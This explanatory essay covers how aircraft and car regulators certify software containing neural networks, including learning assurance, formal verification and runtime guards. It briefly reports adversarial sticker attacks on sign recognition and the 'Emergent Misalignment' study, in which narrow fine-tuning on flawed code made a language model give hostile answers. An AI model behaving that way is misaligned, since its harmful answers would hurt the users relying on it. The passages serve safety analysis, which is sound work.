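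Slow change and high cost are harder to avoid with this method. Each change means going back through the affected requirements, reviews and tests, so aircraft makers have a reason to change as little as they can. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process as slow and expensive, but say the industry knows how to carry it out. They also warn that a developer of everyday software can't reach the same reliability by trying harder at what it already does, because critical systems need different methods. A company that releases a new version every few weeks would have to either release less often or give up much of the evidence that these reviews and tests provide.

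Car makers use some of the same techniques. ISO 26262 recommends modified condition/decision coverage most strongly for level D, its strictest level. But in the United States no regulator has to see the results before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which don't require ISO 26262. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall once the car is on sale.

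The contrast with aviation is smaller than the formal rules suggest. The FAA must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, but it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. It had delegated much of the work on MCAS to Boeing. Outside approval helps only if the regulator knows enough about the design to question it, and Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA how much more powerful MCAS had become. Nothing about cars requires self-certification, since European authorities approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

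## Why neural networks do not fit the established checks

The routine for flight software works because people write down what a program should do, and programmers turn that into instructions that other people can read. Nobody writes down a neural network's behaviour this way. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The last layer scores how likely each part of the image is to contain a pedestrian. The weights start random. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer for each example image, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Programmers write the training program and choose the layers, but they don't set the individual weights.

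Aviation engineers noticed early that neural networks do not fit the established checks. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a project by Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others, attributes this partly to the lack of explicitly specified behaviour. The industry's agreed list of the gaps is a 61-page statement of concerns from a joint committee of two standards bodies, published in 2021 in an American edition, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and a European edition, EUROCAE's *ER-022*. The European edition was announced as an analysis of why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns.

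### Which checks fail

The first problem is writing the requirements. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by leaders of the joint committee, gives pedestrian detection as an example of a task that is difficult to specify. A programmer told to "detect a pedestrian" would need to know whether this includes someone in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume, a worker halfway out of a manhole or a face on the side of a bus. Even a complete list wouldn't specify the patterns of pixels these produce. Developers therefore collect images, have people mark the pedestrians, and use the examples in place of a definition. If the images include no wheelchairs, the requirement has a gap. It is much harder for reviewers to debate what is missing from a million photographs than from a page of written requirements.

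Engineers can still specify some requirements, such as how far away the detector must work, how quickly it must respond, and what the car must do with the result. In his slides, Cofer (2023) places the gap in the middle of the development process and shows the stages before and after it as mostly unchanged.

Tracing fails more completely, because engineers can trace the code that multiplies the weights to a requirement to multiply them, but this doesn't show how the network handles pedestrians. No single weight corresponds to "detect people in wheelchairs", and changing one weight may affect the output for every kind of pedestrian. EASA examined the problem in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. In the report on the second project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) observe that data and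 code together determine what such a system does. Engineers therefore also can't use tracing to find behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, if most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the network may learn to rely on the stripes, and a reviewer could not find this by reading the code.

Structural coverage is still easy to measure for a neural network, but it is no longer very informative. The code that runs a network is mostly a few loops. It may include a simple decision, such as replacing negative results with zero, but a single image produces thousands of positive and negative results, which exercise both branches. One test can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. An engineer could replace every weight in a detector with a random number and still get full coverage, even though the detector would no longer work. Because coverage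 of a network is almost always complete, it gives engineers no gaps to investigate, and Cofer notes that it can't reveal unintended behaviour or insufficient training data.

Testing at the limits of a requirement is also less effective for neural networks. It works for an autopilot because the code treats all values between two limits alike, but nobody knows where the corresponding limits lie among all the camera images a network could receive.

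Finally, a person cannot review the design by reading it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), in its summary of the statement of concerns, describes conventional software as designed "by humans for humans". A reviewer who opens a neural network finds millions of numbers. Engineers can produce heat maps that show which parts of an image most affected the output, and these can reveal that a detector relies on zebra stripes. But Gabreau and colleagues warn that somebody then has to prove that the explanation is correct. A heat map also explains only the output for one image.

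### Repeatable but hard to predict

The neural networks that aircraft makers want to certify first have weights that stay fixed after training. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that such a network always gives the same output for the same input. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss the pedestrian every time it receives that image. Engineers know how to achieve this consistency, though it takes some care because chips that add numbers in a different order can round them differently. Non-determinism therefore does not explain why these networks fail to fit the established checks, although people often blame it, as Zietsman does when explaining why aviation's requirements do not work for AI systems.

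Repeatability is less useful in a neural network than in an autopilot. An autopilot's programmer can see that altitude readings of 35,010 and 35,011 feet go through the same lines of code and get nearly the same response. A camera on a moving car almost never delivers the same image twice, so engineers need to predict how the network will respond to new images. They can't tell from its weights whether it will treat the next image like the last one.

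A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The operator can turn off this random sampling and always take the most likely word. This makes the answers repeatable, apart from differences caused by rounding, but it doesn't make the weights easier to review.

Although a frozen network's errors are systematic, Pai shows that engineers can still give it a failure probability, which they avoid doing for conventional software. If input $x$ occurs with probability $\Pr(x)$, the probability of failure is the total for all the inputs that the network $f$ gets wrong:

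$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x:\ f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

The randomness comes entirely from the world, so the failure rate describes a network in a particular environment. If a company moves its cars from Phoenix to Oslo, the rate can change even though the network's weights stay the same.

### From accuracy to safety

Suppose a detector processes ten images a second on a busy street where somebody is always in view, and it finds the pedestrian in 99.9% of them. It processes 36,000 images an hour, so it misses 36. One miss hardly matters, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. Ten misses in a row would leave the car without a detection for a whole second. If the errors were independent, the probability that any given ten images would all be misses is

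$$(10^{-3})^{10} = 10^{-30}$$

This would make a fairly ordinary detector look far safer than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

But images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If low sun behind a pedestrian makes the detector miss them in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. All 36 misses in an hour could happen in a row, lasting 3.6 seconds, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 50 metres. The accuracy is 99.9% whether the misses are spread out or consecutive, so we can't tell from it whether the detector is harmless or deadly.

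Accuracy also gives equal weight to a pedestrian 200 metres away and one directly in front of the car. On a nearly empty road, where perhaps one image in a thousand contains a pedestrian, a program that never reported anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

Pai tries to connect the two properly, starting from the safety target and working down to the network. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A missed warning counts as minor, because the pilots should see the sign anyway, and after dividing up the target Pai allows the detector to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. At the aircraft's highest taxiing speed, the camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently, the probability of seven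 or more misses is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which would give about 0.5 missed signs in 10,000. This requirement is strikingly weak, since the network can miss one image in ten and still meet the target, as long as the misses are scattered.

If a network's misses cluster in the same approach to a sign, even a much better network can fail. Suppose a network misses only one image in a thousand, but all its misses occur in one approach in a thousand, when glare covers the sign throughout. Its miss rate per image is a hundredth of what Pai allows, yet it misses 10 signs in 10,000, five times the limit.

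Pai accepts that the images aren't independent. The paper assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says engineers must check the network with realistic data, in which one image resembles the next. This answers the objection only if they also test complete approaches, because the network in the glare would easily pass the requirement for single images. Engineers would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign to be 95% confident of meeting the target. That may be feasible for a warning whose loss has only minor consequences. A limit a thousand times stricter would require 15 million approaches, and testing then has the same problem as it does for conventional software.

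### Unfamiliar conditions

All these estimates assume that the inputs in service resemble those in the test. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite for any guarantee about performance on unseen data. Training gives a network the right answers only for its examples, so it doesn't ensure a sensible output in conditions those examples don't cover. The output may also have a high confidence score, so the rest of the system gets no sign that anything is wrong.

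In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) added simulated snow, fog, blur and other disturbances to standard test images. The detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance. Training them on images with altered textures reduced this loss considerably, but developers have to think of a condition before they can train for it.

In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported night tests of automatic emergency braking in three real cars. Two of them hit a dummy wearing reflective strips, like those on road workers' clothing, without slowing down. Over all the trials, with various clothing and lighting, those two cars hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, while the third avoided it in all but one, which shows that the failure isn't inevitable. The tests can't establish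 how much of this was due to a neural network, since the manufacturers don't publish their designs. But reflective strips are meant to make people easier to see, so a tester who relied on human experience would probably have expected them to help.

### Inputs altered to deceive

An attacker can deliberately look for a network's errors. Training involves calculating how to change the weights to reduce the error, and an attacker can use the same calculation to find a change to the image that increases it. The change can be small enough that people ignore it.

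In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their network misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. To most drivers it would have looked like a vandalised stop sign.

Attacks that work on research networks don't always work on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some worked every time against certain functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier research suggested. One reason is that many systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker hiding a sign has to prevent the system from recognising it throughout the car's approach. The same memory could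 help an attacker adding a fake sign, since the system may need to recognise it only briefly.

A neural network's probability of failure depends on how often each input occurs, and an attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion image that causes a failure can show it to every passing car. A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is therefore little evidence of safety under attack.

### Retraining

When engineers find an error in conventional software, they change a few lines and trace which requirements and tests the change affects. To correct a network, they usually add examples and retrain it, which can alter nearly all its weights. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test set before retraining and 80 after. The new version is better on average, but those 80 might include 50 that the old version detected. If most of those 50 are children, the update has made the car more dangerous for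 children.

The clearest measurements of such side effects come from language models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's model. The share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. OpenAI presumably intended only the first change. It didn't disclose what it had changed in the model, so the comparison can't show that one drop caused the other.

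In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The experiment shows that narrow training can change behaviour in areas where nobody would think to retest. It doesn't show how often a well-meant correction goes wrong, because the researchers were damaging the model on purpose.

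### From the cameras to the steering

In many driverless cars, networks identify the objects around the car and conventional software uses the results to decide where to drive. Engineers can at least specify and test these intermediate results, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Some developers now train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed. Tesla wrote in its release notes for version 12 of its driver assistance software that one such network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving.

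This removes the stage at which engineers could measure how often the system fails to detect pedestrians. A test can show that the car didn't slow down, but engineers then have to find out whether the network failed to detect the person or responded wrongly. The weights also encode the rules for giving way and keeping a distance, which programmers could otherwise have written and reviewed.

The right answer is also harder to define for choosing a path than for detecting a pedestrian. An image either contains a pedestrian or it doesn't, but a driver can often pass an obstacle safely on either side, and the average of the two paths leads straight into the obstacle. Developers commonly use recordings of human drivers as examples, so any bad habits in the recordings become part of the requirement.

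*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early Nvidia system of this kind, which learned to steer from about 72 hours of driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. That was impressive for so little data, but the figure has the same weakness as accuracy per image, because safety depends on what happens in the other 2%.

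A single network may drive better than a system with separate stages, which gives developers a reason to accept that engineers have fewer ways to check it. When a car has separate stages, the second stage never receives what the first leaves out, such as the way a pedestrian glances at the traffic before stepping out. A single network can use that information.

### The comparison with a driving test

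Defenders of neural networks can reply that nobody has specified human perception either. No regulator has a complete definition of what a driver must recognise, and nobody can trace a driver's decision to a particular brain cell. Governments license drivers by testing them. In Britain, a candidate reads a number plate from 20 metres away and drives for about 40 minutes.

The reply refutes the view that safety requires a complete specification, because no human driver would count as safe by that standard. It also shows that an examination can be good evidence about something the examiners can't inspect.

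However, a driving test can be short only because examiners already know a lot about people. A 40-minute drive can't measure how often someone will cause a fatal crash. The examiner assumes that the candidate has the same kind of eyes and brain as millions of other drivers, whose accident record is known. Someone who stops for an adult in daylight will almost certainly recognise a child in a raincoat. The reflective strips showed that nobody can assume this of a network, so it would need a far longer test with more varied scenes.

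Passing an unsafe network by mistake also matters more than passing an unsafe driver, because a driver's unusual blind spot makes one car dangerous, while a network's would be present in every car that uses it.

Retraining a neural network to park might make it worse at detecting cyclists, so examiners would have to test its detection of cyclists again after every update. People can keep their licences for years while they go on learning, because a lesson in parallel parking doesn't make them worse at noticing cyclists.

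## Assuring the data, the training and the trained network

Aviation regulators have kept the conventional process for the system as a whole and changed the part of it that covers producing the network. Engineers can't usefully review the weights, so they check the data, the training and the trained network instead. EASA, the European regulator, calls this learning assurance. The main difficulty, as Aviation Today (2021) reported when EASA proposed the idea, is guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample of data will also perform adequately on new data.

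Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through the tests. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, turns the V into a W. The first half of the W ends when engineers have verified the trained network on the computers used to train it. In the second half, they rebuild the network for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. Pai's detector of "no entry" signs on taxiways can illustrate the steps, though the details added here are invented.

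### Defining the conditions and the data

Engineers start with the conditions in which the whole system must work, such as the airports, the weather and the taxiing speed. They then use these to derive an operational design domain for the network itself. A camera adds parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The network's domain can be narrower than the system's. If the aircraft may taxi in fog but the detector needs 200 metres of visibility, something else has to cover operation in lower visibility. The range required for one parameter can also depend on another. For example, the detector might only have to recognise signs at shorter distances at night. EASA also asks for a requirement to detect inputs outside the domain.

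This step yields a list of parameters and ranges, traced to the conditions of the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) applied this kind of process to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and obtained a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use. But some properties, such as being partly hidden behind a fuel truck, are hard to measure. A person or another network has to judge them, whereas a program can measure brightness.

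EASA next wants engineers to write data requirements, which serve much of the purpose that low-level requirements serve for code. They specify where the data may come from, how people label them, how accurate and detailed they must be, and how to protect them from corruption. Engineers also divide the data into three sets. They train the network on the first, use the second to choose between trained versions, and hold back the third for the final test. Machine-learning engineers call the second set "validation data", a term unrelated to requirements validation.

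Engineers then have to show that the data meet these requirements. Two of them, completeness and representativeness, can conflict. A complete set covers every part of the domain, and a representative one has conditions in the same proportions as real operations. If it snows on one day in 200, a representative set has few snowy images, perhaps too few for the network to learn from. Engineers can add more snowy images to the training data. But to estimate how often the detector will miss signs in service, they need a test set with realistic proportions, or they have to correct for the difference.

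Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Ten parameters, each split into five ranges, give $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Covering every pair of ranges is manageable, since there are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. But it could miss a failure that occurs only when snow, low sun and a dirty lens are present together.

The training and test sets must also be independent. If engineers shuffle all their images and divide them at random, pictures taken a tenth of a second apart will end up in both sets. The network will then do well on the test partly because it has already trained on almost the same pictures. Keeping all the images from each taxi run in one set avoids this, and keeping all the images from each airport in one set is stricter. The evidence from these checks is a record of where each image came from,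 how often labellers disagreed, and how many images cover each part of the domain.

### Training and verifying the network

Training yields the weakest evidence. Engineers record the network's design, the settings, the data version and their reasons for choosing one trained version over another, so that others can repeat the work. These records show that the engineers controlled the process, but a carefully documented process can still produce a bad detector.

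Verification must show that the trained network performs well enough, handles unfamiliar examples and gives the same answer when the input changes only trivially. Suppose the detector misses 900 signs in 10,000 independent test images. Engineers can then be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 9.5% in similar conditions, which is within Pai's limit of 10% per image. Theorists can also derive limits on the error from the training data and the complexity of the network, but for large networks these are usually too loose to be very useful.

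The average can still hide a dangerous gap. Perhaps only 400 of the images show dusk, and the detector misses 120, or 30%. Pai's system needs to find a sign in at least 6 of 12 images to confirm it. At that miss rate, it would fail to confirm nearly 4% of signs at dusk even if the misses were independent, far above the 2 in 10,000 that Pai allows. Engineers therefore have to report results for each part of the domain as well as the total.

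If engineers find the gap at dusk, they collect more images and train the network again, and EASA expects such loops. But each time they use the test set to decide what to change, it becomes a little more like training data. After several rounds they need a new test set, which is expensive if the images come from real aircraft.

### Moving the network to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small, slower chips. The conversion may replace precise decimal numbers with whole numbers between -128 and 127, or add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, look for a way to show that the network's verified properties still hold after the conversion. A description of the trained network links the two halves of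 the W. It lists the network's operations and how they connect, and programmers use it as their specification.

Suppose the detector also estimates the distance to a sign, and its error must not exceed 10 metres. Write $f$ for the true distance, $\hat f_1$ for the trained network's estimate and $\hat f_2$ for the estimate on the aircraft's hardware. Over any set of test images,

$$\max|f-\hat f_2| \;\le\; \max|f-\hat f_1| + \max|\hat f_1-\hat f_2|$$

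If the trained network is wrong by at most 8 metres, the converted one meets the requirement as long as their outputs never differ by more than 2 metres. For a yes-or-no answer, engineers can count the test images where the scores are so close that a small difference between the networks could reverse the result, and assume the converted network gets all of them wrong.

Valot and colleagues found that converted networks could keep their verified properties even with less precise numbers. Engineers can also copy every rounding step exactly, which takes much more work but leaves no difference between the two versions to allow for. With either method, the comparison covers only the images that engineers ran through both versions.

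The conversion tools are also a problem. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) say that TVM, a widely used compiler, makes so many changes to a network that engineers have difficulty tracing them. They wrote a simpler compiler that lets engineers inspect the intermediate results after each step, and used it to run LeNet-5, a small network designed to read handwritten digits, in simulation. A detector for a real aircraft would be much larger.

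Finally, engineers test the network on its real hardware, including whether it produces its output in time, and run the usual tests of the whole system. By then they have good evidence that the aircraft carries the network they verified, and moderately good evidence about how that network performs within its domain.

### What the rules require so far

Most of the rules for this process were still drafts in late 2026. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, which the two bodies will publish as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It covers only networks that are trained on examples with known answers and whose weights stay fixed in service. Developers can't use it for functions that the hazard analysis puts above level C, the level for failures that could cause physical distress or possibly injuries. The standard would cover a network that warns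 about taxiway signs, but almost certainly not one that moves the elevator.

According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, the first ballot on the American edition ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and at the end of October its web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026. Worked examples are not due until June 2027. Developers will probably need them, because the standard sets objectives but doesn't prescribe how to meet them.

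The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is reasonable only if the thresholds are based on the hazards, as Pai's were. A developer who chose a threshold of 99% accuracy because the network could reach it would learn little about safety.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA's web page, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It sets out a general framework and covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026 it was still moving towards those requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares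 for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

The third issue of EASA's concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with no person present. EASA's Levels 1 to 3 are degrees of automation and are unrelated to the software levels A to E, so covering more automated systems doesn't mean that EASA would accept networks in more critical functions.

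Developers don't have to wait for the final rules. EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements a regulator writes when existing rules don't cover a new feature.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) goes less far, setting out principles but no detailed requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use and so needs a different kind of assurance. The FAA wants to start with less critical uses and build on experience. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since the people who design or use a system remain responsible for it. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both regulators as still developing guidance.

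ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for car functions that use AI. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, check the data throughout its life cycle, analyse the causes of wrong outputs, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system on the road. This process has much in common with EASA's, but it has no equivalent of the level C ceiling, and American regulators don't require manufacturers to follow it. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, and ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

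### Proving what a small network will do

Tests cover only some of the inputs a network could receive. For some networks, engineers can also prove that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. This is called formal verification, and its standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

Its designers had worked out the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for much of the hardware on aircraft. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, totalling less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

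Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the others for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The network can be wrong for inputs where the table it imitates was right. Testing every combination of 100 values for each input would take 10 billion tests and still leave the values in between untested.

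A much smaller network shows how a proof can cover the gaps. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The network has two units that replace negative results with zero, and adds them together:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose the output $y$ must never exceed 1.5. The quick method is to bound each unit separately. Since $x_1-x_2$ lies between -1 and 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the bounds gives $y\le 2$, which doesn't prove the requirement. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be 1, because they depend on the same inputs. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1-x_2\le 1$. If $x_1<x_2$, then $h_1=0$ and $y=x_2-x_1\le 1$. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the output never exceeds 1.

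Each unit can be either zero or positive, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ cases to check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to about $2\times10^{90}$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a program called Reluplex that avoids checking most of these cases by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

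Reluplex proved that "clear of conflict" never has the best score when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. It proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours altogether. Proving that a single network always gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away took 50 hours.

Another property required one network to either repeat its advice or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Reluplex ran out of time on a few other problems.

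Tools have improved a great deal since then. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, the leading entries now solve the ACAS Xu problems within the time limit of about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The leading tools also solve most of the competition's problems about image classifiers with a few million weights, and have solved most of those about VGG-16, which has about 138 million.

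The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it must cover as well as the size of the network. The VGG-16 problems concern tiny changes to the pixels of particular images, while the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole regions of airspace for a network thousands of times smaller.

### What a proof leaves out

Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover individual pieces of advice, but people want to know whether the aircraft will collide. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the movement of both aircraft. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, and still found situations in which an early version of the compressed system led to a collision. The properties proved earlier were true but not enough to ensure collision avoidance, which shows a gap in requirements validation.

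Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited small rounding errors to find inputs that broke properties a verifier had supposedly proved. Rounding is therefore another reason to verify the network again on the aircraft's hardware.

The most serious limit of proof is that engineers must first state the property formally. They can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of angle, distance and speed, because those are the network's inputs. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of values show a pedestrian.

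For images, they usually prove something more modest. They take one photograph $x_0$ that a person has labelled, and prove that the answer stays the same for every image $x$ in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every pixel value } i$$

Such a proof rules out some attacks and some effects of camera noise. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step further on, because moving a dark coat across a bright background changes many pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$. Proofs for a million photographs would still leave out nearly all the images a car could receive. Engineers can sometimes express brightness or a slight rotation as a single number and prove that the answer stays the same over a range of values, but they still have to start from a labelled photograph.

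### Whether the ceiling will rise

The committee has not promised to raise the ceiling above level C, but its reasons for the ceiling give some support to people who expect regulators to accept networks at higher levels. In its slides, the committee describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology and calls for an incremental approach. The FAA also wants to proceed in steps. Uncertainty due to novelty should shrink as engineers gain experience, much as it did for fly-by-wire controls. However, the next issue of the standard is supposed to cover more kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, and nothing on EUROCAE's list of planned documents mentions more critical functions.

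Others, including Bloomfield and Rushby, expect critical systems to continue to need a guard. If the safety argument depends on the guard, a more critical system could use a network without anyone having to show that the network itself meets level A.

Part of this disagreement depends on how much testing is possible. Engineers can't test any software long enough to show that it meets the limit for catastrophic failures, but the limit for a level C failure condition is about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. If a network's errors alone could cause such a failure, engineers would need about 300,000 hours without one to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the network running but not in control, would accumulate those hours in five or six weeks. The same fleet would need ten years for level B. Engineers can therefore use flight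 experience to build a strong case for a camera-based network at level C, but not at level A.

Supporters of a higher ceiling can fairly reply that regulators accept conventional level A software without such a test because people understand the code. Learning assurance might give people a comparable understanding of a small network with a few numeric inputs. A proof covers every input in its range, which conventional testing can't do, and engineers can compare the network with the table it imitates. Regulators could reasonably raise the ceiling for such networks first, provided somebody also proves properties of the whole system, as Bak and Tran tried to do.

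The case for guards is much stronger for networks that interpret camera images. More data and better tests will make these networks more reliable, but they don't give engineers a formal description of a pedestrian to check the networks against. Whether a guard can do better depends on what it can measure without solving the same recognition problem.

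## Limiting a network with guards, backups and human operators

Engineers can also assume that a network will sometimes be wrong, and build the rest of the system to catch its mistakes. The safety argument then depends mainly on whatever catches them, which can be ordinary software that people know how to specify and review, a second system that does the same job as the network, or a person.

### How a guard works

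*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop that repeats while the machine is running. A complex controller, which may be a network or a human pilot, proposes a command. A guard checks whether the command is safe given the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. If it is, the guard lets it through unchanged. Otherwise, the guard either hands control to a simple backup controller or changes the command just enough to make it safe.

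The hard part is defining "safe". A rule that a car must never touch a wall is not enough, because a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't broken it yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that obey the rule from a smaller safe set, $C_S$, in which the controller can go on obeying it. If $x(t)$ is the machine's state at time $t$, the safe set must satisfy

$$x(t_0)\in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in C_S \quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0$$

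so a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it.

For a car whose backup is to brake, a rough version of this set is easy to write down. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, the brakes respond after a time $t_r$ and then slow the car at a rate $a$, the distance $d$ to the obstacle must satisfy

$$d \;\ge\; v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs more than 100 metres, so a guard that assumed a dry road would start braking far too late.

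That formula doesn't depend on how the network chose its command. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guard therefore gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again when they change the controller. This is a large advantage with networks, since retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

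The best-known form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when the system comes close to breaking a safety condition. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers the general approach for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way.

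A guard could also get around the level C ceiling on networks. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain that if the guard and backup meet level A, current practice may allow the complex function they protect to meet only level C. A network developed to level C could then, in principle, work inside a level A system. But the guard would have to detect every network failure that matters, in all operating conditions, and no network failure could be allowed to disable the guard. Fenn and colleagues think engineers may be able to isolate the guard from the network's failures, but they are unsure whether it can feasibly detect every such failure that matters.

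### The F-16's ground-collision guard

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller. If the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, flying nearby, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over around the third shout and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

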